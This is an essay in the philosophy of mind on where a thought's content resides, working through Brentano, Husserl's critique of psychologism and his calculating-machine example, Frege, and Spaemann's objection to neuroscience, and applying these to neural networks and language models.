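# Whether Meaning Can Be Located in Brains or Machines

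## What it means to ask where a thought's content is

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything. The word comes from a Latin verb for aiming or stretching toward, and it covers beliefs, hopes, fears and memories as well as intentions to act. The content of a thought is what someone thinks, says or judges on a given occasion, such as that the ice is melting or that 2 + 2 = 4.

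Philosophers have long disagreed about whether content has a place in the physical world. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, argued in 1900 that the laws of logic are not laws about how minds work, and the German philosopher Robert Spaemann later objected to locating meaning in the brain at all. The dispute now extends to computers that answer questions in fluent prose. In both cases, the answer depends a good deal on what "in" means when someone says that a meaning is in a brain or a machine.

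### Brentano's passage and its puzzles

The modern discussion begins with Franz Brentano, Husserl's teacher. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), he looked for a feature shared by all mental phenomena that would separate psychology from the natural sciences. He found it in what he called "reference to a content, direction toward an object", in a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*. For example, when we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love or desire, there is something we love or desire. Brentano added that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it."

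Brentano's technical name for this feature, "intentional inexistence", has misled many readers. According to Crane, in *Brentano on intentionality*, the "in" means "inside". The object exists in the mental act, and in 1874 Brentano was not thinking about unreal objects in particular. He discussed those in 1911, when he observed that a thinker must exist but the object of her thought need not. By then he had also given up the idea that thinking is a genuine relation between two things. McGinn, in *Intentionality and Space*, finds a tension in the original wording, because the object has to be both distinct from the mental act and within it. If I hallucinate pink rats, I have to mention pink rats to identify the experience, but no part of the experience is pink or a rat.

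A thought's relation to its object differs from ordinary relations. Nobody can sit on a chair that does not exist, but a person can want a two-ton diamond even if there is no such thing, to use an example from Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987). They also argue that people who believed in Poseidon were not just believing something about the idea of Poseidon, since even sceptics agree that the idea exists, and the believers believed in a god. It also matters how the thinker picks the object out. If Jones is the Mad Strangler and I sit next to Jones, I sit next to the Mad Strangler whatever I think, but I can hope that Jones will marry my sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will.

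Thoughts can also be wrong. Smoke means fire in a sense that requires there to be a fire, so smoke cannot be mistaken. But people can say "fire", or believe there is one, when nothing is burning. Any account that ties content to reliable correlation therefore has to explain why some occurrences of a word or belief count as errors, when all of them have causes.

Later philosophers concluded from Brentano's remark about physical phenomena that minds are not physical, since minds have intentionality and nothing physical can have it. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm made this argument influential in the 1950s. Moran (1996), in *Brentano's Thesis*, replies that Brentano never held it. By "physical phenomena" Brentano meant colours, sounds and warmth as they appear in sensation, so he was denying that a heard note is about anything and making no claim about nerve cells. The Routledge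 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brentano, Franz Clemens (1838–1917)* (1998) credits him with the view that no physical science could replace psychology, and Tănăsescu (2019) reports that he firmly rejected attempts to reduce psychology to physiology. I think these readings conflict less than they seem to, because one can believe that physiology will never replace psychology without taking a view on what minds are made of. Brentano did become a dualist, but much later, according to Moran.

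The claim now called Brentano's thesis is that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality. Pains may be mental states without it, since it is hard to say what a throbbing pain is about, and printed sentences seem to have it even though they are not mental states.

### The act and its content

Suppose Anna works through a proof in Vienna on Monday and judges that there is no largest prime number (a prime is a whole number above 1 that is evenly divisible only by 1 and itself). On Thursday, in Lagos, Ben reads a different proof and judges the same. These are two separate events, and one may have been quick and confident and the other slow. Yet Anna and Ben agree, so there must be something they agree on. Now suppose Carla judges that there is a largest prime. Anna's judging and Carla's judging both occurred, but what Anna judged and what Carla judged cannot both be true.

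The act of thinking is an event, and its content is what the thinker judges. Everyday words blur the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "belief" can mean a person's state or the content of that state. Brentano used "presentation" to mean the presenting, an episode in one person's life, and not the thing presented. The logician Gottlob Frege, by contrast, reserved the word "thought" for something objective that is true or false regardless of who thinks it. Moran objects that Brentano never separated the mental episode from whatever in it conveys the meaning. Husserl did separate them, after studying Frege and the earlier logician Bernard Bolzano. Fréchette (2019), in *The Origins of Phenomenology in Austro-German Philosophy*, traces Husserl's attack on psychological accounts of logic to that reading.

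The content of a thought also differs from its object. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, but someone who does not know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. The two beliefs would have different contents, though both are about the same planet. A thought can also have a content when the object it seems to be about does not exist. Anna's judgment that there is no largest prime has a true content, even though there is no largest prime for it to be about.

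The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished tokens, which are particular physical occurrences, from types, which are repeatable kinds. The sentence "the cat saw the dog" contains five word tokens but only four word types, because "the" occurs twice. If Anna writes her conclusion in German and Ben writes his in English, they produce tokens of different sentence types with the same content. The distinction also applies to brain states. Anna's neural activity on Monday is a token of a type that could recur in her a month later or occur in Ben.

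### Original and derived intentionality

Printed sentences are about things, although they are not minds. The usual defence of Brentano is that sentences get their aboutness from the people who use them. A row of ink marks is about Napoleon because people who know of Napoleon use it to communicate about him. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, defines original intentionality as intentionality that one cannot explain through other intentional phenomena. According to the defence of Brentano, only mental states have original intentionality.

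Dennett and Haugeland discuss machines that seem to be borderline cases. An encyclopedia has derived intentionality. If it is loaded into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user may feel that somebody is there, but on the traditional view the machine is still a tool, and its answers get their meaning from the people who made and use it. Their best example is a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, and a good slug puts it into the same state by mistake. The machine is then shipped to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, coins that were for years struck from the same stock as quarters and that a standard machine could not distinguish from them. It works exactly as before, but now an American quarter is the slug. The change in users and their purposes has changed what the state means and which occurrences of it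 are errors.

Those who believe in original intentionality say that people differ from the drinks machine, because a person's belief is about quarters however anyone else interprets it. Daniel Dennett says that the difference is one of degree at most. He argues that natural selection shaped brains for purposes much as engineers shaped the machine, and he sees no deeper kind of aboutness in either. The definition of original intentionality allows for an explanation in terms that don't mention intentionality, such as causes or biological functions, and many philosophers have looked for one. Jerry Fodor, whom Speaks quotes, gave the motive: "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else."

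### Four things "in the brain" can mean

Anna judges that there is no largest prime. That is the content of her thought, and her brain is in some state while she thinks it. People who say that the content is "in" her brain may be making any of four claims.

The strongest claim is that the content and the brain state are identical, one thing under two descriptions, so whatever is true of one is true of the other. If the content were Anna's token state, it would have begun and ended on Monday, and Ben could not have judged the same thing on Thursday. A defender of identity will more likely say that the content is a type of state, which Anna and Ben can share, but must then explain what puts two different brains, or a brain and a computer, in the same type of state.

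Saying that a content is located somewhere is a weaker claim than saying that it is identical with something there. A letter can lie in a drawer without being the drawer, and a content might be inside a skull without being identical with anything else in there. Even the weaker claim is awkward, because beliefs look local but can be about distant things. My belief about a politician I have never met is a state of mine, yet being about him is essential to it. Mathematics is more awkward still. McGinn observes that we do not apprehend numbers as things in space, and yet many minds can grasp the same number.

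Hardly anyone denies that Anna's judging depends on her brain, since an injury could end her ability to do arithmetic. Brentano accepted this dependence in 1874 while holding that mental phenomena are quite different in kind from physical ones. But the injury stops the act of judging, and people who agree about that disagree about whether the content of the judgment also depends on anybody's brain.

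Finally, a brain state might carry a content as a card carries a recipe. The card has a location and a weight, while the recipe is on the card in the sense that someone who can read will find it there. If the card burns, the recipe survives on other cards. We still need to explain what makes these marks carry this recipe. The marks on the card do so because of how people read them. But a brain has no reader inside it, or if it does, the same question arises about that reader.

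If a thought's content is identical with a brain state, and that state has a location, then the content is located there too. But a content could be located in a brain, depend on it, or be carried by it without being identical with any part of it.

### Three questions

Two questions about brains therefore need separate answers. The first is what contents are, and so whether the content that Anna and Ben both judged true is a physical thing. The second is what it takes to have a content, and so whether Anna's judging that there is no largest prime is anything over and above physical facts, perhaps including facts about her history and surroundings.

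Most philosophers of mind have worked on the second question. Speaks describes their task as completing the sentence "an internal representation x has the content p if and only if …", with candidates such as "p's being the case causes x" or "x has the biological function of being present when p is the case". The sentence uses p without explaining what kind of thing p is, so a philosopher could complete it in purely physical terms and still think that p is as abstract as a number.

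A third question is whether today's machines have contents of their own, or only contents derived from the people who build and use them. Artificial intelligence researchers call part of this question the symbol grounding problem, which Schweizer describes as the problem of connecting a computer's internal symbols to the things they are supposed to represent.

The answers can come apart, as the following positions show. All of them are coherent on their face, whatever their other merits.

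| Are contents physical? | Is having one a physical matter? | Do present machines have any? | A view with these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Contents are kinds of physical state, and some machines are in states of those kinds |
| Yes | Yes | No | Contents are kinds of physical state, but so far only nervous systems are in them |
| No | Yes | Yes | Contents are abstract; physical organisation settles which ones a system has, and some machines have the right organisation |
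| No | Yes | No | Contents are abstract; having one takes physical causes or a history that present machines lack |
| No | No | Yes | Having a content is a further, non-physical fact, which accompanies the right organisation in any material |
| No | No | No | Having a content takes a non-physical mind, and machines have none |

The missing pair, physical contents grasped by a non-physical mind, is odd but not absurd. On some theories, the object of a thought is part of its content, so a mountain is part of what I think when I think about it. An immaterial soul could presumably think about mountains too.

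Real positions often answer only some of the questions. The American philosopher John Searle held that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality and that running a program is never sufficient. Moisl sets out both propositions in *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning*. The first makes having a content a matter of biology, and the second implies that no machine understands merely because it runs a program. Neither settles whether contents are physical, so Searle's argument fits both the second and fourth rows of the table.

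### Neurons, programs and language models

A neuron is a cell that passes on electrical signals. Other neurons release chemicals onto it at junctions called synapses, which raise or lower the voltage across its membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second down its fibre, which releases chemicals onto the next cells. Learning consists largely of changes in the strength of synapses, and a thought involves patterns of firing across very many cells. A computer program is a list of instructions for changing one pattern of symbols into another. The symbols are physical states in the machine, usually voltages, which engineers treat as 0s and 1s. The processor responds only to the voltages, and the same string of 0s and 1s can stand for a number, a letter or a shade of grey, depending on how people and other parts of the system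 use it. The same program can also run on machines with quite different parts.

A large language model is an unusual program because engineers do not write most of what determines its behaviour. The program cuts text into short pieces (confusingly, also called "tokens") and turns each into a long list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic then transform these lists, mixing in information from earlier pieces, until the last layer yields a probability for every possible next piece. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The arithmetic uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually came next in some existing text more probable. Further training rewards answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. When someone uses the finished model, the weights normally stay fixed and only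 the intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the text. Many current systems write out long working before they answer, and can use other programs, such as a calculator or a proof checker, whose results are added to the text. The engineers can read every weight and activation, but they have to run experiments to learn what any of them does.

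## The calculating machine in Husserl's case against psychologism

The *Prolegomena to Pure Logic*, the first volume of Husserl's *Logische Untersuchungen* (1900, reprinted 1968), is largely an attack on psychologism, the view that the laws of logic and mathematics are, or rest on, laws about how minds actually work. In section 22 Husserl discusses a calculating machine, which in 1900 meant a mechanical device with gears and numbered wheels. He writes that natural laws govern the order in which its figures appear, and that this order is the one arithmetic requires, given what the figures mean. But nobody explaining the machine's movements physically would cite the laws of arithmetic instead of the laws of mechanics.

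Suppose a clerk enters 7 + 5 and the wheels stop at 12. A mechanic can explain this from the gears, the springs and the positions in which the wheels started. If a worn tooth makes the wheels stop at 11, the mechanic can explain that just as well, and nothing in either explanation depends on the first answer's being right and the second's being wrong. Husserl adds that the starting positions are indispensable to the causal explanation and have no bearing on whether the result is correct. (He took it for granted that the machine adds, which the American philosopher James Ross later disputed.)

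Husserl uses the calculating machine in an argument about human thought. He imagines an ideal person who always thinks as logic requires. The German logician Christoph Sigwart had said that in such a being logical necessity would also be a real necessity, one that produces actual thinking. Husserl replies that some causal laws must explain why this person never contradicts herself, but that the law of non-contradiction is not one of them. The machine shows that a thing can conform to the laws of arithmetic without those laws causing its operations.

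Theodor Adorno later called the comparison deceptive, because somebody had to build the machine so that its mechanics fitted arithmetic, or it would not give correct answers. He was right about that, so arithmetic does belong in the explanation of why the machine has the gears it has. But it enters that explanation through an engineer who knew some arithmetic, and that knowing is an event with causes and effects like any other.

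### What the psychologists of logic held

Vargas (2026), in *Logic, Science and Philosophy from the Husserlian Criticism of Psychologism*, dates the word "psychologism" to 1866, when Johann Erdmann applied it to a philosopher who wanted to base all philosophy on psychology. It has mostly been a term of abuse, and the people it describes disagreed with one another about many things.

John Stuart Mill held that logic, so far as it is a science at all, is a part or branch of psychology. He thought the principle of non-contradiction, that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, was one of our earliest generalisations from experience. In his view, we form it by noticing that belief and disbelief are different states of mind that exclude each other. Mill was not consistent about this. Vargas cites David Godden's view that Mill sometimes treated logic as being about mental processes and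 sometimes as being about their objects. The German philosopher Theodor Lipps wrote more bluntly in 1880 that logic is either the physics of thinking or nothing at all.

Sigwart is harder to classify. He thought the contrast between true and false plays no more part in psychology than the contrast between good and evil does, and Husserl quotes this with approval. But Sigwart also explained what a logical ground is in terms of a compulsion to think something, and held that nothing is true unless some intelligence thinks it.

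There is a simple argument for views of this kind. Logic books are about concepts, judgments, inferences and proofs, which all seem to be things that minds do or produce. Just as finding rules for working wood requires knowing about wood, finding rules for thinking should require knowing about thinking.

Husserl thought the usual replies to psychologism failed. Some critics said that psychology studies how we think and logic how we ought to think. Psychologists could answer that correct thinking is one kind of thinking, so its laws are special laws of psychology. Other critics said that basing logic on psychology would be circular, because psychology, like every science, presupposes logic. But a scientist can reason in accordance with the rules of logic without using them as premises, just as an artist can make beautiful things without knowing aesthetics. And if the objection were sound,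 logic would be circular too, since logicians must also reason logically.

### Vague, probable and about facts

Husserl's own strategy is to suppose that psychologism is true and work out what the laws of logic would then be like. His favourite example is the inference medieval logicians named Barbara: if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C. Barbara is exact, and the psychology of 1900 had no laws that were comparably exact. Its best-known laws, those of the association of ideas, described only roughly which ideas tend to follow which. Husserl pointed out that vague laws can still be valuable, as those of meteorology are. But if Barbara rested on vague laws, it would be vague too.

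Husserl argues that even a better psychology, with exact laws, would not be enough, because we know laws of nature only by induction from observed cases, which makes them probable at best. No scientist of his day, he says, took Newton's law of gravitation to be absolutely valid, since infinitely many slightly different formulas would fit the same observations within the margin of error. Einstein replaced the law fifteen years later. By contrast, Husserl thinks we see a priori, without relying on observation, that Barbara holds, rather than merely presuming it. If every standard of correctness were merely probable, the claim that all knowledge is probable would also be only probable. The claim that it is probable would be only probable too, and so on, with a little confidence lost at each step. Husserl ironically hopes that the series converges on a number greater than zero.

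Husserl also asks what logical laws are about. A psychological version of Barbara would be roughly that, in circumstances U, when people accept premises of form F, a conclusion of form S strikes them as following necessarily. That is a claim about mental events, whereas Barbara is about any classes A, B and C. His test is that whatever a statement asserts must be derivable from it, and nobody can derive from Barbara that a single judgment has ever taken place. The existence of a thinker follows only from the act of stating Barbara, as it would from the act of stating anything else.

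This last point proves less than Husserl supposed. "Ice floats on water" does not refer to molecules, and nobody could deduce their existence from it by logic alone, yet molecules explain why it is true. A psychologist could say that facts about minds similarly explain why Barbara is true.

A better reply starts from bad reasoning. People often argue that if it has rained, the street is wet, and that since the street is wet, it has rained. This mistake has psychological causes, just as good reasoning does, so a defender of psychologism must explain which psychological laws are the laws of logic. Lipps proposed that we think correctly when the mind follows its own laws, free of habit, tradition and inclination. In section 22 Husserl asks where anyone has shown that such undisturbed thinking is correct. To find out, we would have to compare it with a standard of correctness that came from somewhere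 else. Even if everyone came to find the wet-street inference compelling, it would still lead from true premises to a false conclusion whenever a street cleaner had wet the street and it had not rained.

### True for humans

If the laws of logic depended on the human mind, a different kind of mind might have different ones. Cajthaml (2011), in *Husserlova kritika psychologismu a její pokračování u R. Ingardena*, sets out Husserl's case against this "species relativism", the view that what is true for a species is whatever its constitution makes it count as true. If humans have to judge that S is P, and Martians have to judge that S is not P, both judgments are true by the relativist's standard, although each denies the other. Husserl says that this conflicts with what the words "true" and "false" mean. If the Martians mean something else by "true", they and we are not disagreeing about truth.

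Husserl also argues that psychologism undermines itself. Its defenders offer it as a scientific theory supported by reasons, but it removes conditions that any theory must meet to be true or to be supported by reasons.

A determined relativist will not accept that "true for humans" and "true for Martians" contradict each other, because on the relativist's view nothing is simply true. The charge of self-refutation is harder to answer. If psychologism is true only for people whose minds work in a certain way, its defenders have only described how their own minds work, which gives Husserl no reason to agree with them. But Mill need not be a relativist. He can say that the principle of non-contradiction holds everywhere, even for Martians, and that we learned it from experience. Against Mill, Husserl has to rely on the exactness and certainty of logic, and he admits that thoroughgoing empiricists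 accept the consequences he finds absurd.

### Counting and the number five

Husserl thought that psychologism owed its appeal to a confusion between acts and their contents. In section 46 he turns to arithmetic. Without counting we would have no concept of number, and psychologists are entitled to study counting, since it happens to particular people at particular times. But the number five is not anybody's counting of five things, nor anybody's idea of five. It is a form that any group of five things exemplifies. Acts of counting begin and end, and it makes no sense to say that five does. (Husserl later took a similar view of works of art.)

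The same confusion makes logical laws look like causes. If Anna remembers a rule of inference, her remembering may cause her to cross out a line of her proof. Someone who confuses the rule with her remembering it will think the rule caused this, and will conclude that laws of logic are causal laws of thought. Husserl notes that this mistake is easier to make when people also treat laws themselves as causes, though even a law of nature only describes how causes work.

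### Frege's review

On the usual account, Husserl had once accepted psychologism himself. His *Philosophy of Arithmetic* (1891) explained number partly through the mental acts by which we collect things together. Frege reviewed it in 1894 and treated it as a case of what he called a widespread philosophical disease. According to Kusch's *Psychologism* (1995), Frege's main complaint was that Husserl turned the meanings of words, concepts and objects into kinds of idea. Husserl also said that we form general concepts by attending to some properties of things and ignoring the rest. Frege answered that this erases the distinction between what is private to one mind and what everyone can share. Six years later Husserl made much the same argument, and many philosophers concluded that the review had converted him.

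Historians doubt that Frege's review turned Husserl against psychologism. Vargas quotes Carlo Ierna, who points out that Husserl did not react to the review and that, to judge from Frege's letters, their later correspondence was as friendly as before. Ierna thinks Frege did influence Husserl, but mainly through *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), which Husserl had read in the 1880s. Claire Ortiz Hill goes further and argues that uncritical reading of the review has given philosophers a distorted picture of Husserl's *Philosophy of Arithmetic*, a book they hardly know.

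The *Prolegomena* supports the doubters. In a footnote, Husserl withdraws his 1891 criticism of Frege's antipsychologism and recommends two of Frege's books, from 1884 and 1893, but he does not mention the review. Elsewhere he credits Bolzano and the German philosopher Hermann Lotze with decisively influencing him. His silence about the review does not prove that it had no influence, since few authors like to cite a hostile review of their own work. But he could have found the arguments in the two books. Frege had contrasted the vagueness of psychology with the exactness of mathematics in 1884. In 1893 he had objected to the logician Benno Erdmann that truth cannot vary from one species to another, and had called the laws of truth "boundary stones set in an eternal foundation".

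### The German critics

The *Prolegomena* made "psychologism" a label that every German philosopher wanted to avoid, though few escaped it. Kusch devotes a chapter to German criticisms of the book from 1901 to 1920. These covered, among many other topics, the distinction between real and ideal laws, the independence of truth from thinkers, and the appeal to self-evidence. Vargas reports that Kusch found no agreement in that period on whether Husserl's arguments were decisive or even new.

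Sigwart replied in 1904 that only opinions can be true or false, and that opinions need somebody to hold them. He therefore called it "mythology" to turn propositions into independent beings. The obvious objection is that there were stars before there were minds to think so. Sigwart can reply that if anyone had thought at the time that there were stars, the thought would have been true. This keeps truth independent of what people happen to think without adding timeless propositions to the world. The position is reasonable, and it gives up most of what Husserl was attacking.

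Paul Natorp, who had argued against psychologism before Husserl did, wondered whether Husserl had proved his case or only raised the issue. He also thought that Husserl had separated logic from psychology so sharply that he could not say how timeless logical laws relate to the thoughts people have at particular times. Husserl had part of an answer. Three is greater than two, so three books on the table are more than two books in the cupboard, although the arithmetical law is not about books. Likewise, it follows from the law of non-contradiction that if Anna and Carla contradict each other, they are not both right. In a 1903 review, Husserl said explicitly that truths about mental facts can follow from an ideal law without making it a psychological one.

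That explains how logic applies to thinkers, but not how thinkers know any logic. Husserl said we know it through *Evidenz*, the insight in which we see that something is so. Both Sigwart and the experimental psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who had taught Husserl, objected that such insight is a mental event and that Husserl was therefore relying on psychology after all. This objection fails against his view of the laws, since an act of insight can be psychological without its content being so. It is more serious for his account of knowledge, which has to explain how an event in somebody's mind reveals a law that has no place or date and causes nothing. Saying that we see it explains little. Husserl offered a fuller account in the sixth of the *Logical Investigations*, and complained in a later draft preface that critics had judged the first volume without the rest.

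Only the charge of circularity has lasted. Vargas quotes a modern version from Robert Hanna, who argues that Frege and Husserl keep asserting that logic is necessary and a priori but never prove it independently, so their arguments convince only people who already agree. Natorp's doubt pointed in this direction, and José Gaos similarly observed that Husserl assumes that ideal objects exist without demonstrating it.

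Hanna is right about the arguments from vagueness and probability. Somebody who thinks that logic is a very well confirmed generalisation will not be persuaded by the claim that it is certain. The argument from bad reasoning does not have this fault, because it needs only the premise that people sometimes find invalid inferences convincing, which no psychologist denies. It makes a good case that a law of logic does not describe how anybody thinks, and that even a complete psychology would not show which inferences are valid. It does not prove that logic is a priori or that there are ideal objects such as propositions and numbers, and a philosopher can reject psychologism without accepting either claim.

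Much less follows from the calculator example about thinkers. Husserl allows that correct judgments have natural causes, just as incorrect ones do. A materialist who holds that every judgment is a brain event can accept the whole example, and so can someone who believes in immaterial souls.

According to Kusch, psychologism lost in Germany partly because "pure" philosophers and experimental psychologists were competing for status and institutional power, and the outcome depended on contingencies. This doesn't make Husserl's arguments worse, but it does mean that the later agreement among philosophers that he and Frege had refuted psychologism is weak evidence that they had.

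### Lopes and the thinking machine

Jesse Lopes, a philosopher at Boston College, reads section 22 as an early statement of the computational theory of mind. According to this theory, whose best-known defender was Fodor, thinking consists of operations on mental symbols that depend only on the symbols' form and are arranged so that true premises lead to true conclusions. Just after discussing the calculator, Husserl mentions "our thinking machine" (*unsere Denkmaschine*). Lopes takes him to claim that one kind of thought is computational and that it causes a second kind, the insight by which we recognise the computed results as correct.

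The German supports this less than the English does. Lopes quotes J. N. Findlay's translation of Husserl's *Logical Investigations*, in which our own thought-machine "might very well function similarly". In the German, Husserl asks whether our thinking machine could not work in a similar way, except that the insight arising in another thinking would always have to recognise its course as correct. Findlay's "one kind of thought" is "the one thinking" (*des einen Denkens*) in the original, so Husserl may mean two stretches of thought of the same kind. He then says the second thinking could belong to the same machine or to other machines, so the first need not be what produces it. Lopes also says that arithmetical propositions fix the meanings of the machine's figures, but "fix" has no counterpart in the German.

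Lopes has better evidence in an essay of 1891 and in chapter 9 of the *Prolegomena*. In both, Husserl asks how people who use symbols without insight so often reach true results, and he looks for a psychological mechanism with purely natural causes. This does sound like a request for a theory of Fodor's kind. Lopes then argues that phenomenology, as a descriptive science, has to become explanatory if it can, and that only a symbol-processing machine could supply the explanation. The claim about the machine is a large assumption, and Lopes concedes that in 1929 Husserl seems to have denied that every descriptive science must become explanatory.

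Husserl was open to the possibility of a computational theory of thinking, but section 22 does not commit him to one. He argues there that even if machines did all our thinking, including the checking, explaining what caused a result would still be different from assessing whether it was correct. He does say that the calculator is not a thinking machine and that it understands neither itself nor the meaning of what it does. But he gives no argument for this, and he doesn't say that no machine could understand.

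### Are neural networks psychologistic?

In *On the psychologism of neurophenomenology*, Lopes (2024) favours machines that follow rules for symbols over neural networks, arguing that networks are psychologistic because they rely on an empiricist theory of abstraction. On that theory, a child who sees many red things acquires the concept of red by disregarding their differences and keeping what they have in common. Husserl thought this circular. The red things may also be alike in size or shape, so the child would already need a general idea of colour to pick out colour as the relevant likeness.

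Lopes objects that the theory reduces our ability to think of a type to our history of meeting its tokens. He concludes that a network has the same fault, because it also acquires its categories from many examples. Frege had made a similar complaint about Husserl's own account of general concepts in 1894. Lopes stood by the comparison with empiricism in his reply to a critic, *Naturalization without associationist reduction* (2023). In *Cognitive Science, Phenomenology, and the Unity of Science* (2024), he describes networks as the modern form of Hume's association of ideas, and contrasts association with phenomena he considers irreducibly a matter of syntax, or form.

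The conclusion does not follow from Husserl's arguments. Psychologism is a view about what makes the laws of logic true, and a neural network is a mechanism. A researcher who uses one to model how children learn to add can agree with Husserl that nothing about the children makes 7 + 5 equal 12. Husserl accepted that our knowledge of logical laws begins with experience of particular cases, and denied only that the cases are premises from which the laws follow. Running a network on adjusted weights does not make arithmetic a branch of statistics, just as running a calculator on gears does not make it a branch of mechanics.

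It is also doubtful that networks as such are limited to association. A unit that receives two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and switches on when their sum exceeds 1.5 computes "and", because it is on only when both inputs are on. Other settings yield "or" and "not", and with enough such units an engineer could build the circuits of an ordinary computer. Lopes could reply that an engineer chose those settings, while he is concerned with networks that learn their settings from examples. His claim would then be about a way of learning, and whether it can produce anything besides clusters of similar examples is partly an experimental question.

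The charge reflects a serious worry about what a trained network's states represent. If their content depended entirely on the examples used in training, they might represent a range of similar things and never a type such as roundness. Lopes mentions an argument from Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn that two networks could have exactly the same pattern of connections while the place that stands for "round" in one stands for "square" in the other, so the pattern alone would not determine what either network represents. This worry is about what it takes for a state to have content, not about what makes logic true. It also applies beyond networks, since a program that manipulates symbols purely by their form would run the same way if its symbols for "round" and "square" exchanged meanings.

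## A proof in a mathematician's brain: Spaemann's objection

About a century after Husserl made his case against psychology, Robert Spaemann made a similar one against neuroscience in *Seelen* ("Souls", 2010), an essay defending the everyday habit of attributing souls to people and animals. Spaemann (1927–2018) taught philosophy in Stuttgart, Heidelberg and Munich. He thought that scientists in a rising field with a lot of explanatory power tend to overrate the field, as sociologists and psychologists once did, and that neuroscientists were now doing the same.

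In an objection of less than a page, Spaemann distinguishes signs from signals. A signal triggers a reaction, whereas a sign stands for something as something. He argues that researchers can find only spatial states in a brain. These include states that meanings can trigger, such as fear and desire, and even the state of concentrating on a mathematical problem, but not the meanings themselves. He writes that "intentional contents have no counterpart in the brain" (translated from the German).

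Spaemann then lists what he thinks would follow if they did have one. We could read the infinitesimal calculus off a brain, along with a Mozart string quartet and Michelangelo's *Pietà Rondanini*. Brain research would unite all the sciences and humanities. An error in a mathematical proof would be as much a "positive" brain state as its correction, and one state would pass into the other according to the laws of physics. He thinks stating these consequences is enough to show that they are absurd, and he credits Husserl with settling the matter.

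In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood drew a map on which one of Kempe's steps fails. Suppose a scanner had recorded Kempe's brain as he wrote down that step, and Heawood's as he found the fault. Both recordings would show cells firing as physics and chemistry require, and Kempe's need not show anything missing or damaged. Yet the proof was wrong for all eleven years, whether or not anyone was thinking about it.

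### The argument in five steps

Spaemann does not state his premises, so the numbered version below is a reconstruction. It adds a premise that is not in his paragraph, that many people can share one proof. This premise comes from Husserl's distinction between acts and their contents.

1. A proof is valid or invalid. (Mathematicians do speak of invalid proofs, as in Kempe's case.)
2. A neural event is neither valid nor invalid. It just happens.
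3. Many people can go through the same proof, but each neural event happens in only one head.
4. If a proof were a neural event, whatever was true of the proof would be true of the event.
5. So a proof is not a neural event.

The third and fourth premises rule out only the view that a proof is a token event in one head, and a materialist can reply, as before, that a proof is a type of event. But Kempe's proof also appeared in a journal, and printed ink has no anatomy in common with nerve cells. The type would have to be a pattern or a role that cells, ink and electronic circuits can all have. Many materialists accept this. They think a proof is abstract in roughly the way a chess opening is, and that playing an opening doesn't require an immaterial mind.

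The second premise is more doubtful. When a player pushes a bishop straight forward, the movement of the wood is both a physical event and an illegal move. The rules of chess make it illegal, and no measurement of the wood would reveal this, but the illegal move is still that physical movement. A materialist can likewise say that Kempe's faulty inference was a neural event, and that it was faulty because of something beyond his neurons. If so, an error is as positive a state as its correction, just as an illegal move is as real a movement as a legal one, and the consequence Spaemann considers absurd is true and harmless. Husserl's point about the calculating machine is the only part of the objection that survives. No one could tell from a complete physical description of Kempe's brain alone that he had made a mistake.

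Spaemann's own wording is harder to defend than the reconstruction because it denies that a content has any counterpart in the brain, not just that it is identical with a brain state. Kempe wrote one sequence of words rather than another because certain nerves moved his hand. If thinking of a different step had made no difference to his brain, his nerves could not have carried that difference to the page. So something in the brain has to vary with what a person thinks, just as a record's groove varies with the music without being the music. (How much of this researchers can decode is an experimental question.) Spaemann partly concedes the point when he allows that meanings can trigger fear and desire. Husserl's arguments don't settle the question either, since they are compatible with every judgment being a brain event.

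In *Rationality and Faith in God*, Spaemann (2005) gave an audience in Munich another argument against explaining the mind through neurons. A patient in severe pain goes to a neurologist. The neurologist cannot find the neural activity that normally accompanies pain and tells him that he is not in pain, because pain consists in that activity. Spaemann says any of us would answer that we know better than the doctor whether we are in pain.

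This relies on the special authority people have over their own sensations. Nobody has such authority over a proof, and Kempe was wrong even though he was convinced. The pain example is about what experiences are, while the proof example is about a standard that thinking can fail to meet, so a philosopher could accept either one and reject the other. Some materialists have been careful about this. Axel Hutter's *Spiritual Objectivity* (2006) notes that in 1965, when Richard Rorty discussed the theory that sensations are identical with brain processes, he left out thoughts because they "would raise a host of separate problems".

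### Striving and failing

Spaemann traced intentionality back to something that people share with animals. In *Personen* (1996), he writes that there are no mistakes in the physical realm except those that physicists make, because only something that is out for something can miss it. A stone with a piece missing does not fall short of anything, but a hare with three legs is more than statistically unusual. It falls short of what a hare is, because it fits its surroundings less well, feels worse and is less likely to survive.

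The German term for this "being out for something" is *Aussein-auf*. Anselm Ramelow, who studied with Spaemann, writes in *Teleology and Transcendence* (2018) that it involves a kind of absence. A hungry animal lacks food, and this lack determines what would satisfy it. Matter, by contrast, is what it is and lacks nothing. This helps explain why Spaemann found it absurd for an error to be a "positive" state.

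Spaemann thinks machines only seem to strive. A homing torpedo seeks its target only from our point of view, while an animal really does seek food, even though only we understand what hunger is good for. Keeping a room at the same temperature is likewise not a goal of the processes inside a thermostat. People arranged those processes to keep the temperature steady, and people compare it at different times and call it the same. *Seelen* extends this to computers, which carry information because we use certain physical states as carriers. This is the familiar idea that machines have only derived intentionality, but with a different account of where the original kind comes from. Unlike a tortoise, which is what it is however we regard it, a bicycle is one thing only as long as we treat it as one.

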